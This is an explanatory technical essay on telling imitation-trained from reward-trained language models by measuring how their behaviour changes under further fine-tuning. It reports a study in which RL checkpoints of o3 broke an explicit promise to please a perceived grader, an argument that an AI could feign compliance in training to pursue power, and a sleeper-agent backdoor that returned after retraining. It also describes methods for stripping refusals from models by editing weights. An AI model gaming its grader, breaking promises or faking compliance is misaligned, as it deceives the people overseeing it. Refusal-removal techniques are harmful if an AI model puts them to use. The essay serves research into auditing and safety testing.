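# Probing training provenance through a model's response to further fine-tuning

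## The question and the training methods behind it

Two language models can give the same answers after being trained in different ways. Suppose a developer teaches one model to decline requests for dangerous chemistry by training it on thousands of written refusals, and teaches another by letting it answer, scoring its answers, and reinforcing the ones that scored well. Both models now decline in much the same words. The question is how to tell them apart if the training records are gone.

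A model's training provenance is the history of data, training signals and stages that produced its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). One proposed way to recover some of that history is to train the model a little more and measure how fast and how far its behaviour changes. The idea is that two models with matching outputs may respond differently to the same extra training because they were originally trained in different ways.

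Outsiders rarely have full records of how a model was trained. The training section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the sources of the pretraining data but only mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", without naming the methods. Even models with downloadable weights often have training recipes that are undisclosed or only partly documented, as Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. Their own model is an exception because they released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every major stage of training.

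### How the training methods work

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Instella-MoE was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Most of the behaviour people recognise in a chatbot comes from the later stages, together called post-training.

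Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual form of imitation training. Developers collect prompts *x* with demonstrated responses *y*, from people or from another model, and adjust the weights θ so that the model gives those responses more probability. Researchers call a model seen in this way, as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given an input, a policy, and write it π. SFT moves the weights in the direction

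$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The formula averages the small weight changes that would most increase the log-probability of each demonstrated response in the dataset *D*.

In online reinforcement learning (RL), the main form of reward training, nobody supplies the response. The model samples its own, and a person, a program or a second model scores it. The update, called the policy gradient, is

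$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The gradient term is the same as before, but *y* now comes from the model itself, and a weight *A* multiplies each term. *A* can be the raw reward or, more often, the advantage, which is the reward minus the model's average reward on that prompt. If a model samples ten answers to a maths problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.2, so the right answers get a weight of +0.8 and the wrong ones −0.2. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. SFT, in contrast, keeps pulling the model toward the demonstrated wording even after it answers correctly every time.

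Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT is a special case of the policy gradient, a method used in RL. The reward is zero unless the sampled answer exactly matches the demonstration, in which case it is one divided by the model's probability of producing that answer. A demonstration that the model would have produced one time in a thousand therefore gets a weight of 1,000. This is how SFT can push a model toward outputs it would almost never produce. Ordinary RL cannot easily do this because the model has to sample those outputs before they can be rewarded.

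The best-known form of preference optimisation is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes it as training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, each measured relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model.

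Any of these methods can update all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product *BA* is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts about 131,000. But *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA models at rank 32 trailed fully trained ones by 13% on a maths benchmark after large-scale SFT. So "the same further training" means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenter updated all the weights or used LoRA.

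### What each method leaves open

Strictly speaking, SFT constrains the model only on the demonstrated responses. The main practical gap is that the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because every token in a demonstration follows a correct beginning. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves come in positions that a novice seldom reaches. A demonstration also doesn't specify the reason for the response. A written refusal is equally consistent with refusing because the request is dangerous and refusing because it contains the word *chlorine*.

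Reward training has a different limitation, which is that it does not favour one answer over another when both score the same. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove this for an idealised update that raises expected reward with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The update multiplies the probabilities of all answers with equal reward by the same factor. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.6. With reward 1 for either correct answer and a penalty strength of 1, the update moves these to about 0.47, 0.16 and 0.37. A is still three times as likely as B, a preference that came from earlier training. Huang and colleagues also show that in real training, sampling noise builds up over many updates and tends to narrow the range of answers,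 so the ratio does not stay intact over a long run.

A single score at the end also doesn't show where an answer went wrong, and it provides no information about outputs the model never samples. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further.

These gaps are the reason to expect the proposed test to show anything. Pretraining, an earlier training stage or chance determines whatever a training method leaves open, and the results can differ between two models that have given the same answers to every question checked so far.

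### When two models count as matched

To say that two models "behave alike" one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The standard choice is the KL divergence, which for distributions *P* and *Q* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose that on some prompt model *P* refuses half the time and model *Q* refuses 90% of the time. The divergence from *P* to *Q* is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero only if the two models agreed exactly. The order matters, because the divergence from *Q* to *P* is about 0.37. SFT and RL use different orders. SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to anything the data contain. RL runs often add a penalty on the divergence from the current policy to a frozen reference model, to keep the policy close to the reference.

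A claim of behavioural matching needs a stated set of inputs and a stated tolerance. The tolerance specifies how much disagreement is allowed, on what measure, and whether the limit applies to the average input or the worst one. Without both, the claim has almost no content, since any two models match on some inputs at some tolerance. Equal benchmark scores are an especially weak kind of match, because two models can both score 70% while failing on different questions.

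Differences in rare behaviour are hard to detect. Suppose one model complies with a dangerous request one time in 100 and another one time in 10,000. The divergence between them is tiny, about 0.04 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, but the first is 100 times as likely to comply. If a tester samples each model fifty times, there is about a 60% chance that neither complies. The tester would need roughly 300 samples in a row without compliance to say with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below 1%.

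Close matches exist. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on maths problems. It then trained a fresh copy of the base model by on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its own answers and the teacher, here the RL-trained model, grades every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The divergence between student and teacher fell to nearly zero, and the student recovered the teacher's benchmark score in under ten update steps, where RL had needed 70. The two models therefore have the same starting point and nearly the same policy on maths, but different training signals. They are not quite the pair this inquiry needs, because the student learned from its own samples rather than purely by imitating fixed demonstrations, and the match covers only maths problems. Thinking Machines built the pair to compare training costs, not to see how the two would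 respond to more training.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Training a model further could test any of three things: how firmly a behaviour is established, which stage of training it came from, or which kind of training signal taught it. Evidence about one is often treated as evidence about another.

Firmness is the easiest to measure. Thinking Machines took Qwen3-8B, an assistant whose post-training had included RL, and fine-tuned it on the company's internal documents. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing in 30% chat data held the score at 79%. This shows that instruction following was fairly easy to dislodge. It does not show that RL made it so, because there was no second model that had learned to follow instructions equally well from demonstrations alone. (The proposal that fine-tuned models drift back toward their pretraining behaviour,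 known as elasticity, is likewise a claim about firmness in the first instance.)

Developers who keep checkpoints can compare them to see directly which training stage introduced a behavior, which is impossible with only the final weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of an open model family after each of four post-training stages: SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage based on a charter. At the larger size, RL cut the average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose sharply during the alignment stages, which shows roughly when the finished model's caution arose.

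Knowing the stage a behaviour came from still does not identify the training signal. The order of stages varies, even within one project. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of open models, SFT followed RL at three sizes, while two other sizes had SFT and no RL stage. Jiang and colleagues also describe a growing number of methods that combine demonstrations and rewards in a single stage. A behaviour that fades quickly might therefore have come from reward, a late stage or a short one, and the speed of fading alone does not distinguish between these.

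### Why the kind of signal matters to an auditor

An auditor, someone who checks a model's safety without having built it, can test only some situations. In the rest, a model trained to imitate good conduct might behave differently from one trained by rewarding good conduct. The first has learned what a good response looks like and may do badly in situations unlike any in its demonstrations. The second may have learned to do whatever scores well, which becomes a problem when the behavior that scores well isn't what the developer wants.

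The second worry has some experimental support. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.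 A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

In this run, more reward training was associated with more attention to the grader. However, the run compares only less RL with more RL and includes no imitation-trained model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a check of the method on a model that the researchers trained with plain SFT to defer to its grader. The method correctly identified that model. Imitation can therefore produce a model that follows its grader, and reward training does not always do so, because a reward-trained model can take high-scoring actions out of habit without representing the grader.

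*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for a similar conclusion. An AI that wants reward, an AI that wants long-term power and complies with training to get it, and an AI with a collection of narrow habits could all get top scores in training, but would probably act quite differently once deployed. Learning that reward taught a behaviour would shift an auditor's estimate of which kind of AI is present, but would not identify the motive.

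The label "imitation-trained" is also hard to apply to real products, because most current models have been through several kinds of training, some of them indirectly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists a common recipe in which a small model trains by ordinary SFT on reasoning that a larger model wrote, with no online RL of its own. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with SFT and then RL, and then training the final model to match them through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed RL stage of the previous pipeline. For such a model, "imitation-trained" or "reward-trained" makes sense only as a label for a particular behaviour or stage, and even then one has to say whether it refers to the signal that changed this model's weights or to the one that first produced the behaviour in a teacher.

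## How a retraining test is run and measured

Suppose two models each refuse 90% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. In a retraining test, a tester trains both on the same new data, measures their refusal rates at intervals, and compares the two curves. The interpretation of any difference depends on the data, training settings and controls.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester first records how each model behaves, how well it does on general tasks, and how far apart the two models already are. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models, and the tester should measure this variation before setting a tolerance. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to copies of a small language model, let later training erode them, and measured how quickly each copy relearned them.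 Zhou planned to treat two copies as equivalent if their answers were within 0.03 of each other on the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. But copies with identical histories and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, which exceeded that tolerance.

The training settings also have to match. These include the choice between LoRA and full training, the learning rate (the size of each weight change), and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, which could influence the first few updates of the test. Zhou started every run with a fresh optimiser, kept the learning rate constant, and used all the retraining examples in every update so that their order could not matter.

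Checkpoints should be closest together at the start, when behaviour tends to change fastest. Zhou measured after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates. The gap between copies that had once learned a fact and copies that had not was widest at around two updates and had almost closed by 16, so a single measurement at the end would have missed it.

Finally, the tester needs controls. Running the same retraining on a model that never had the behaviour shows how quickly a model can learn it from scratch. If the experiment first weakens or removes a behaviour, the tester should also retrain an untouched copy to measure the effect of the new data alone.

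### Choosing the retraining data

Untargeted training uses data that do not address the behaviour being tested, such as cookery questions in a test of refusals. It shows how easily ordinary changes to the weights disturb the behaviour. Thinking Machines' fine-tuning on company documents, which weakened instruction following, was in effect such a test. A behaviour that disappears may come back after more training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a planted behaviour that disappeared when researchers trained the model to talk like a pirate and returned when they trained it to stop. It is also hard to be sure that a large dataset is untargeted, because even if only one example in a thousand is a refusal, a set of 260,000 examples contains 260 refusals.

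Training the model on compliant answers to the dangerous requests measures how well its refusals withstand data that directly opposes them. The result is harder to interpret because the model learns a new behaviour while it loses the old one. A model might change quickly because its refusals were weak, or because it was already good at writing compliant answers.

To test whether an older behaviour can easily be restored, a tester can train the model on the kind of data it saw before it acquired its current behaviour, such as plain web text for a chatbot. This is the most direct test of elasticity, but outsiders seldom have the original pretraining data and must use public text instead.

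The remaining option is to weaken the behaviour, then repeat the training that originally produced it. If the model learns faster the second time, some effect of the original training probably survived the weakening. The test requires the original training data or a close substitute.

Any of these can use imitation or reward as the retraining signal. To train against refusals, the tester can either supply written answers that comply or score compliant answers highly. Small initial differences matter more with reward, because it depends on what the model samples. If the tester draws eight answers per prompt, a model that complies once in 1,000 answers will produce a compliant one on fewer than 1% of prompts, while a model that complies once in 20 will do so on about 34%. The second model will probably change sooner, but that reflects its starting behaviour rather than the method that first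 taught it to refuse.

### Reading the curve

It helps to put the behaviour on a common scale. If *B*(*t*) is the refusal rate after *t* steps of retraining, and *B*₀ is the rate before the model had any refusal training, the share of the trained-in behaviour that remains is

$$R(t)=\frac{B(t)-B_0}{B(0)-B_0}$$

*R* starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the behaviour has fully reverted. The following invented results are for two models that refused 10% of requests before refusal training.

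| Retraining steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, refusal rate | 90% | 70% | 50% | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| Model B, refusal rate | 90% | 85% | 80% | 65% | 35% | 10% |

The initial slope is the rate of loss at the start: two percentage points per step for A and half a point for B. Steps to half loss is the number of steps until *R* reaches 0.5, which is 20 for A and about 60 for B. The final plateau is the level where the curve settles. A keeps 30% of its trained-in refusals, while B has lost all of them by the last checkpoint. The area under the curve, divided by the length of the run, gives the average of *R*, which is 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B. B therefore looks firmer on every measure except the plateau. Testers should choose a measure before seeing the curves, because choosing afterward would let them report either result.

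These numbers mean little without a measure of general ability, because any behaviour disappears if training damages the model badly enough. For example, a model that produces gibberish no longer refuses anything. When Zhou overwrote the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate, copies with different histories behaved almost identically because all of them had dropped to guessing. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen to about 1,900, and Zhou excluded this procedure from the analysis.

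Evaluators can test general ability at the same checkpoints as the behaviour, then plot the remaining behaviour against the remaining ability instead of against training steps. If one model has lost half its refusals by the time its maths score has dropped 2%, and another only when its score has dropped 15%, the first model's refusals are easier to remove without other damage, even if the second model changed faster per step.

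In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count a change in behaviour only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10%. For each pairing of a model with a training method, they try 40 combinations of settings and report the largest change within that limit, since a learning rate that suits one model may barely affect another. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A large fall is therefore a good sign of broad damage, but a smaller one does not show that a model is undamaged.

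Plotting behaviour against ability introduces its own bias. A maths score may depend on all of pretraining and a long period of post-training, while a refusal habit may come from a few hundred steps at the end. The refusals would then probably fade first, whichever method taught them. Comparing two models on the same plot is therefore safer than comparing a behaviour with an ability within one model.

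### Savings

When the retraining repeats the original training, the natural measure is savings:

$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{\text{steps to relearn}}{\text{steps to learn first}}$$

Suppose a model needed 400 steps of refusal training to reach a 90% refusal rate, and later training on other data lowered the rate to 20%. The tester repeats the refusal training with the same settings, and the model returns to 90% after 100 steps. Savings are 1 − 100/400, or 0.75. If relearning had also taken 400 steps, savings would be zero. A negative value would mean the training in between had made the behaviour harder to learn.

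The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), used this measure to study his own forgetting. He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited, and then learned them again to the same standard. He saved 58% of the original work after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and about a fifth after a month. Savings could therefore reveal traces of a list he could no longer recite.

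Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show that savings equal the fraction of a memory that survives if memory strength grows by the same amount *ν* with every unit of study. Learning a list in time *L* then gives it strength *νL*. If a fraction *f* survives, relearning in time *L*ₜ has to supply the rest, so *νL* = *fνL* + *νL*ₜ. Dividing by *νL* and rearranging shows that the savings, 1 − *L*ₜ/*L*, equal *f* regardless of how well the person first learned the list.

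Neural networks rarely learn at such a steady rate. If each step instead closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to 100%, and the target is a 90% refusal rate, a model that has fallen to 45%, half the target, would show savings of only 0.26. Savings can still rank models that a tester has treated identically, but a value of 0.5 does not mean that half the behaviour survived.

An outsider usually does not know how many steps the first learning took. One substitute is the number of steps a comparable model needs to learn the behaviour for the first time. This approach is used in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. The Anamnesis Index, as *CovarNav* (2023) describes it, compares the steps an unlearned model needs to come close to its original accuracy on the removed data with the steps needed by a model trained without those data.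 An index well below 1 suggests that information remains, and 1 minus the index is a form of savings. The choice of target also affects how useful the measure is. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) first tried the original model's loss as the target, but models from most unlearning methods reached it within one pass through the data, so the measure could not distinguish between the methods.

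Fast relearning might also come from general familiarity with the material. Zhou tested this by training three groups of copies of the model on different text. The first group trained on the statement that the element of Myrorak, an invented entity, is zoridium. The second trained on text about Myrorak and text about zoridium, but none that mentioned both. The third trained on the statement that Myrorak's element is queltrium. All three then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which eroded most of the first group's advantage. When Zhou taught the zoridium fact again, the first group needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the second, a saving equal to about 18% of the nearly four updates that a completely new fact required. The third group had no detectable advantage over the second, so practice with the question alone did not seem to explain the result. The first group was still somewhat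 ahead when relearning began, but it learned faster even after Zhou adjusted for that head start. The effect is small and comes from one model.

Another way to detect surviving traces is to retrain on only part of the old material and test the rest. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network on 100 random pairs of input and output patterns and then on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the originals. When they retrained it on half of the originals, its performance on the other half initially improved almost as much as on the retrained half. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten of the original pairs.

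The pairs were random, so the network could not have worked out the missing ones from a shared rule. Hinton and Plaut attribute their recovery to the fact that every connection helps to store many pairs, so retraining on some pairs pushes the weights back toward values that suited them all. They calculate that, in a simplified network, retraining one pair helps any other pair a quarter as much as retraining that other pair directly. If direct retraining improves a pair by 1 unit, retraining 50 pairs improves a pair left out by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units and each retrained pair by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units, a ratio of 0.94. Their network also had a second set of rapidly decaying weights, but the analysis does not depend on them. Retraining one pair helps another much less when their input patterns have little in common. This result is a reason to hold some examples back in a modern retraining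 test. If they recover too, and no common rule links them to the retrained ones, the model is probably recovering something it learned earlier.

### Reverse fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made early use of retraining to test whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only hides it. In their method, reverse fine-tuning, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a downstream task, then trained it again on data from the pretraining distribution. They argued that if an ability came back within a few steps, fine-tuning had not meaningfully changed it.

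Their main experiment used small transformers that counted letters in artificial strings. The researchers pretrained a model to count several letters, chiefly *a*, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations to count only *b*. In some conditions it lost the ability to count *a*. They then retrained it to count *a* and compared it with a control, a model pretrained to count *b* and then trained to count *a* for the first time. The control needed 4,500 iterations, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The fine-tuned models recovered in 100 to 1,000 iterations if their pretraining had included a fair amount of *b*-counting, and in about 3,000 if it had included very little. Relative to the control, savings were roughly 0.8 or more in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

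Jain and colleagues used two other tests besides retraining speed. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the *a* task. In most conditions, a simple classifier could also predict the number of *a*'s from the model's internal activations. They concluded that fine-tuning had usually left the ability in place and put a thin "wrapper" around it.

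They then repeated the test on language models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to stop writing plot twists and then retrained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. Before retraining, two of the six fine-tuned models and the control all wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 iterations, these two had reached 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. After 300, they were at 69% and 81%, against 44%. By 3,000 iterations, the control had caught up, at 81%. The other four models started at between 31% and 69%, so part of their lead existed before retraining began. The figures are also rough, since nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories.

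For those two models, retraining did reveal a difference in history that did not show up in the initial twist rate, but the difference was whether the model had ever learned to write twists, not whether it had learned through imitation or reward.

### Recovery by another route

A behaviour can also return without its original mechanism. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusals from five chat models by editing their weights directly. They compared each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction *d* that corresponds to refusing. They then changed the matrices *W* that write to the model's main internal channel, so that their output no longer had any component along *d*:

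$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

In two of the models, the team reduced this component instead of removing it. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. The team then trained all the weights of the edited models with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals, and the rate rose to 61%.

If SFT had restored the old mechanism by undoing the edit, the weights should have moved back toward their earlier values. They hardly did. With *E* for the change that the edit made and *U* for the change that further training made, the fraction of the edit that training cancelled is

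$$-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

This measure is 1 for a complete reversal and 0 for none. Across 20 runs, which included other edits and training methods, it never exceeded 0.0079. Training changed the weights along *d* about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but mostly not in the way that would undo the edit. Retraining apparently restored refusal through a different mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Their measurement covers only the main matrices they edited. Their result means that recovered behaviour, however fast it returns, does not prove that the original mechanism was restored. Proving that requires evidence from inside the model, such as Jain and colleagues' removal of neurons.

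The same SFT barely changed the average refusal rate of the unedited models, which rose from 90% to 94%. But the unedited copy of SOLAR-10.7B rose from 60% to 79%, while its edited copy rose from 4% to 62%. The edit's effect had therefore vanished when measured against the original 60%, but nearly a quarter of it survived when measured against the 79% that the unedited copy reached.

A second edit, which made answers shorter, suggests that the content of the training data matters. The edit cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the same SFT raised it to only 69. The SFT data contained refusals that the models could imitate but little that specifically encouraged long answers. However, two of the five models returned most or all of the way to their original length, and the team did not test this explanation by varying the share of refusals in the data.

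Glass and colleagues also trained the edited models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of reward training in which a model of human preferences scores the answers. The refusal rate afterwards was 7%, almost unchanged from the 6% just after the edit. Five repeats on one model gave rates between 13% and 16%, so the gap between 7% and the 61% that followed SFT is unlikely to be due to chance. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods, which used different datasets and settings, so the gap is not good evidence that imitation restores refusals and reward does not. SFT ran for 1,024 steps and RLHF for about 420, at a tenth of the learning rate. The SFT data also included written refusals for the model to copy, whereas RLHF used only prompts and scores. To isolate the effect of the training signal, a tester would have to use the same prompts for both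 methods and compare models that had moved equally far from their starting points.

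## Why models with the same outputs can respond differently to training

Two models that give the same answers can still change by different amounts under the same further training, which a retraining test requires. This is because the effect of a training step depends both on a model's outputs and on how strongly those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Two models can differ in this sensitivity even if they agree on every prompt.

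### Equal outputs, unequal gradients

Let *f*(*x*) be a model's output on prompt *x*, for example the score it gives to refusing. A training step on some prompt *x*′ moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. For a small step, the output on *x* then changes by about

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\;\ell'(x')\;\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here η is the learning rate and ℓ′(*x*′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on *x*′. That slope depends only on the output, so it is the same for two models that agree on *x*′. The product of the two gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel, depends on the weights, so it can differ between models with the same outputs.

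A simple example is a model with two weights that outputs their product, *f* = *ab*. With weights (1, 4) or (2, 2), it outputs 4. Suppose a tester trains both versions toward an output of 0, with loss ½(*ab*)² and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient is *ab* × *b* for the weight *a* and *ab* × *a* for the weight *b*. In the (1, 4) model the gradients are 16 and 4, so the weights move to 0.84 and 3.96 and the output falls to 3.33. In the (2, 2) model both gradients are 8, so both weights move to 1.92 and the output falls only to 3.69. The kernel is *a*² + *b*², which is 17 for the (1, 4) model and 8 for the (2, 2) model.

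The gap grows as training continues. The (1, 4) model's output falls to 0.04, 1% of its starting value, in about 28 steps, while the (2, 2) model's output takes more than 1,200. Both weights of the (2, 2) model shrink together, so its kernel shrinks too and training slows. In the (1, 4) model, *b* stays near 3.9, which keeps the kernel large.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, study this effect in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix and then another. They prove that one kind of imbalance between the layers, if present at the start of training, persists throughout. In the two-weight model the imbalance is *b*² − *a*², which is 15 for one version and 0 for the other, and very small training steps leave it unchanged. A network can therefore keep a trace of its starting weights throughout training that doesn't show in its outputs. This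 is a reason to expect a provenance test to work, but it is also a problem for the test, because two models trained with the same recipe from different random starting weights could also respond differently.

Much retraining data has nothing to do with the behaviour under test, so it also matters how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. Suppose a model has three weights and outputs *ab* on a cookery question and *ac* on a dangerous request. With weights (1, 4, 4) or (4, 1, 1), it outputs 4 on both prompts. One training step on the cookery question alone, with the same settings as before, lowers the cookery output to 3.33 in both versions, but the dangerous-request output falls to 3.36 in the first version and only to 3.96 in the second. The effect of untargeted training on a behaviour therefore measures how much the weights behind that behaviour overlap with the weights that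 the new data change.

Real language models can also produce the same outputs with different weights. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplies one matrix by a number *c* and divides the other by *c*, which leaves every output unchanged. An ordinary gradient step changes the product by −η(*c*²*U* + *V*/*c*²), where *U* and *V* are the contributions of the two matrices before rescaling. The same holds for the two thin matrices in LoRA.

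The practical effect can be large if someone rescales a model on purpose. Kim made two versions of a small text classifier with identical predictions, then removed 22 attention heads from each, using gradients to choose which. The choices differed in four heads, and the pruned models were 51% and 95% accurate. Without deliberate rescaling, the effect is probably modest. In eight public models Kim checked, values of *c* between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. If *U* and *V* are equal, a value of 0.837 changes the step by about 6%. But some compression tools rescale weights this way, so a tester should check whether one was used on the model.

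The optimiser also affects how large a difference a tester sees. Adam, a common choice, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. One such step lowers the (1, 4) model's output to 3.95 and the (2, 2) model's to 3.96, so the first falls 1.25 times as far as the second, compared with more than twice as far under the plain gradient step.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude that models that compute the same function can behave differently when fine-tuned. They describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. Training the larger architecture in the ordinary way produced a different solution with the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy on a downstream task differed by 10%.

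### Differences hidden in small probabilities

Two models can also respond differently to training because their outputs only appeared to be the same. Suppose each model either refuses or complies with a request, and earlier training has reduced the probability of complying to 0.01 in one model and 0.000001 in the other. A tester who draws only a few dozen samples from each could easily see no compliance from either.

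Now suppose the tester trains both models to comply. Imitation raises the logit by η(1 − *p*) at each step, which is nearly η while *p* is small. With a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the expected policy-gradient step is η*p*(1 − *p*). The extra factor of *p* appears because the model gets a reward only when it samples the compliant answer. The table gives the number of steps each model needs to reach a probability of one half, with η = 0.1.

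| Retraining signal | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 56 steps | about 148 steps |
| Reward (expected update) | about 1,100 steps | about 10 million steps |

Under imitation, the training time depends mainly on how far the logit has to move. The two models' logits start at −4.6 and −13.8, so a 10,000-fold difference in probability becomes a 2.6-fold difference in steps. Under reward, the model stays near its starting point for nearly all of the training time, and the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*, so the second model needs about 9,000 times as many steps as the first. Actual runs also depend on chance. With eight samples per step, the second model would take 125,000 steps on average to comply once.

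The retraining signal therefore determines what the test can detect. Imitation produces a moderate difference that a noisy experiment might miss. With reward, the second model would seem unable to comply, even though imitation restores the answer in 148 steps. The two models differ only in their starting probabilities, so a tester who can read those directly can find the difference without retraining.

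Differences this large occur in practice. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress the answers for 48 of them. For comparison, he trained fresh copies without those 48 facts. In the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, the never-taught copy gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4, or roughly one in 90,000. Versions in which unlearning had changed only the upper layers averaged about −70, a probability below 10⁻³⁰. Sampling would practically never produce an answer that unlikely, so reinforcement learning would have no correct answers to reward.

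A very low probability for the correct answer can be evidence that a model was trained to forget it. A model that never learned a person's birth city should not rank the true city far below the others. In Kaleem's experiments, every unlearned model gave the forgotten answer a much lower log-probability than the never-taught copy did. Part of the drop was general damage, because log-probabilities also fell for people no model had learned about, but the drop was always larger for people whose facts had been unlearned. This check takes less compute than retraining, but it requires a never-taught copy for comparison, which an outsider will rarely have.

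A tester can also miss differences by checking the wrong prompts. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. They then gave the models openings that broke this order, such as *abaa*, and checked whether the models still balanced the letters. An ordinary model did so 43.7% of the time. Two others, also trained on helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates. Test loss could not distinguish the three models because such openings never appear in the test data.

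### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge never learned

The clearest evidence that a model's training history affects relearning comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They built models with different histories, trained them to give nearly the same outputs, and measured how fast each one learned the missing material.

The language version of the experiment used a 100-million-parameter model pretrained on about two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. A second model of the same design, called the oracle, was pretrained on English alone. The bilingual model then learned to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, so that it would respond to Korean like a model that had never seen any. A randomly initialized model learned to copy the oracle in the same way. The arithmetic version used 300-million-parameter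 models. The original model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

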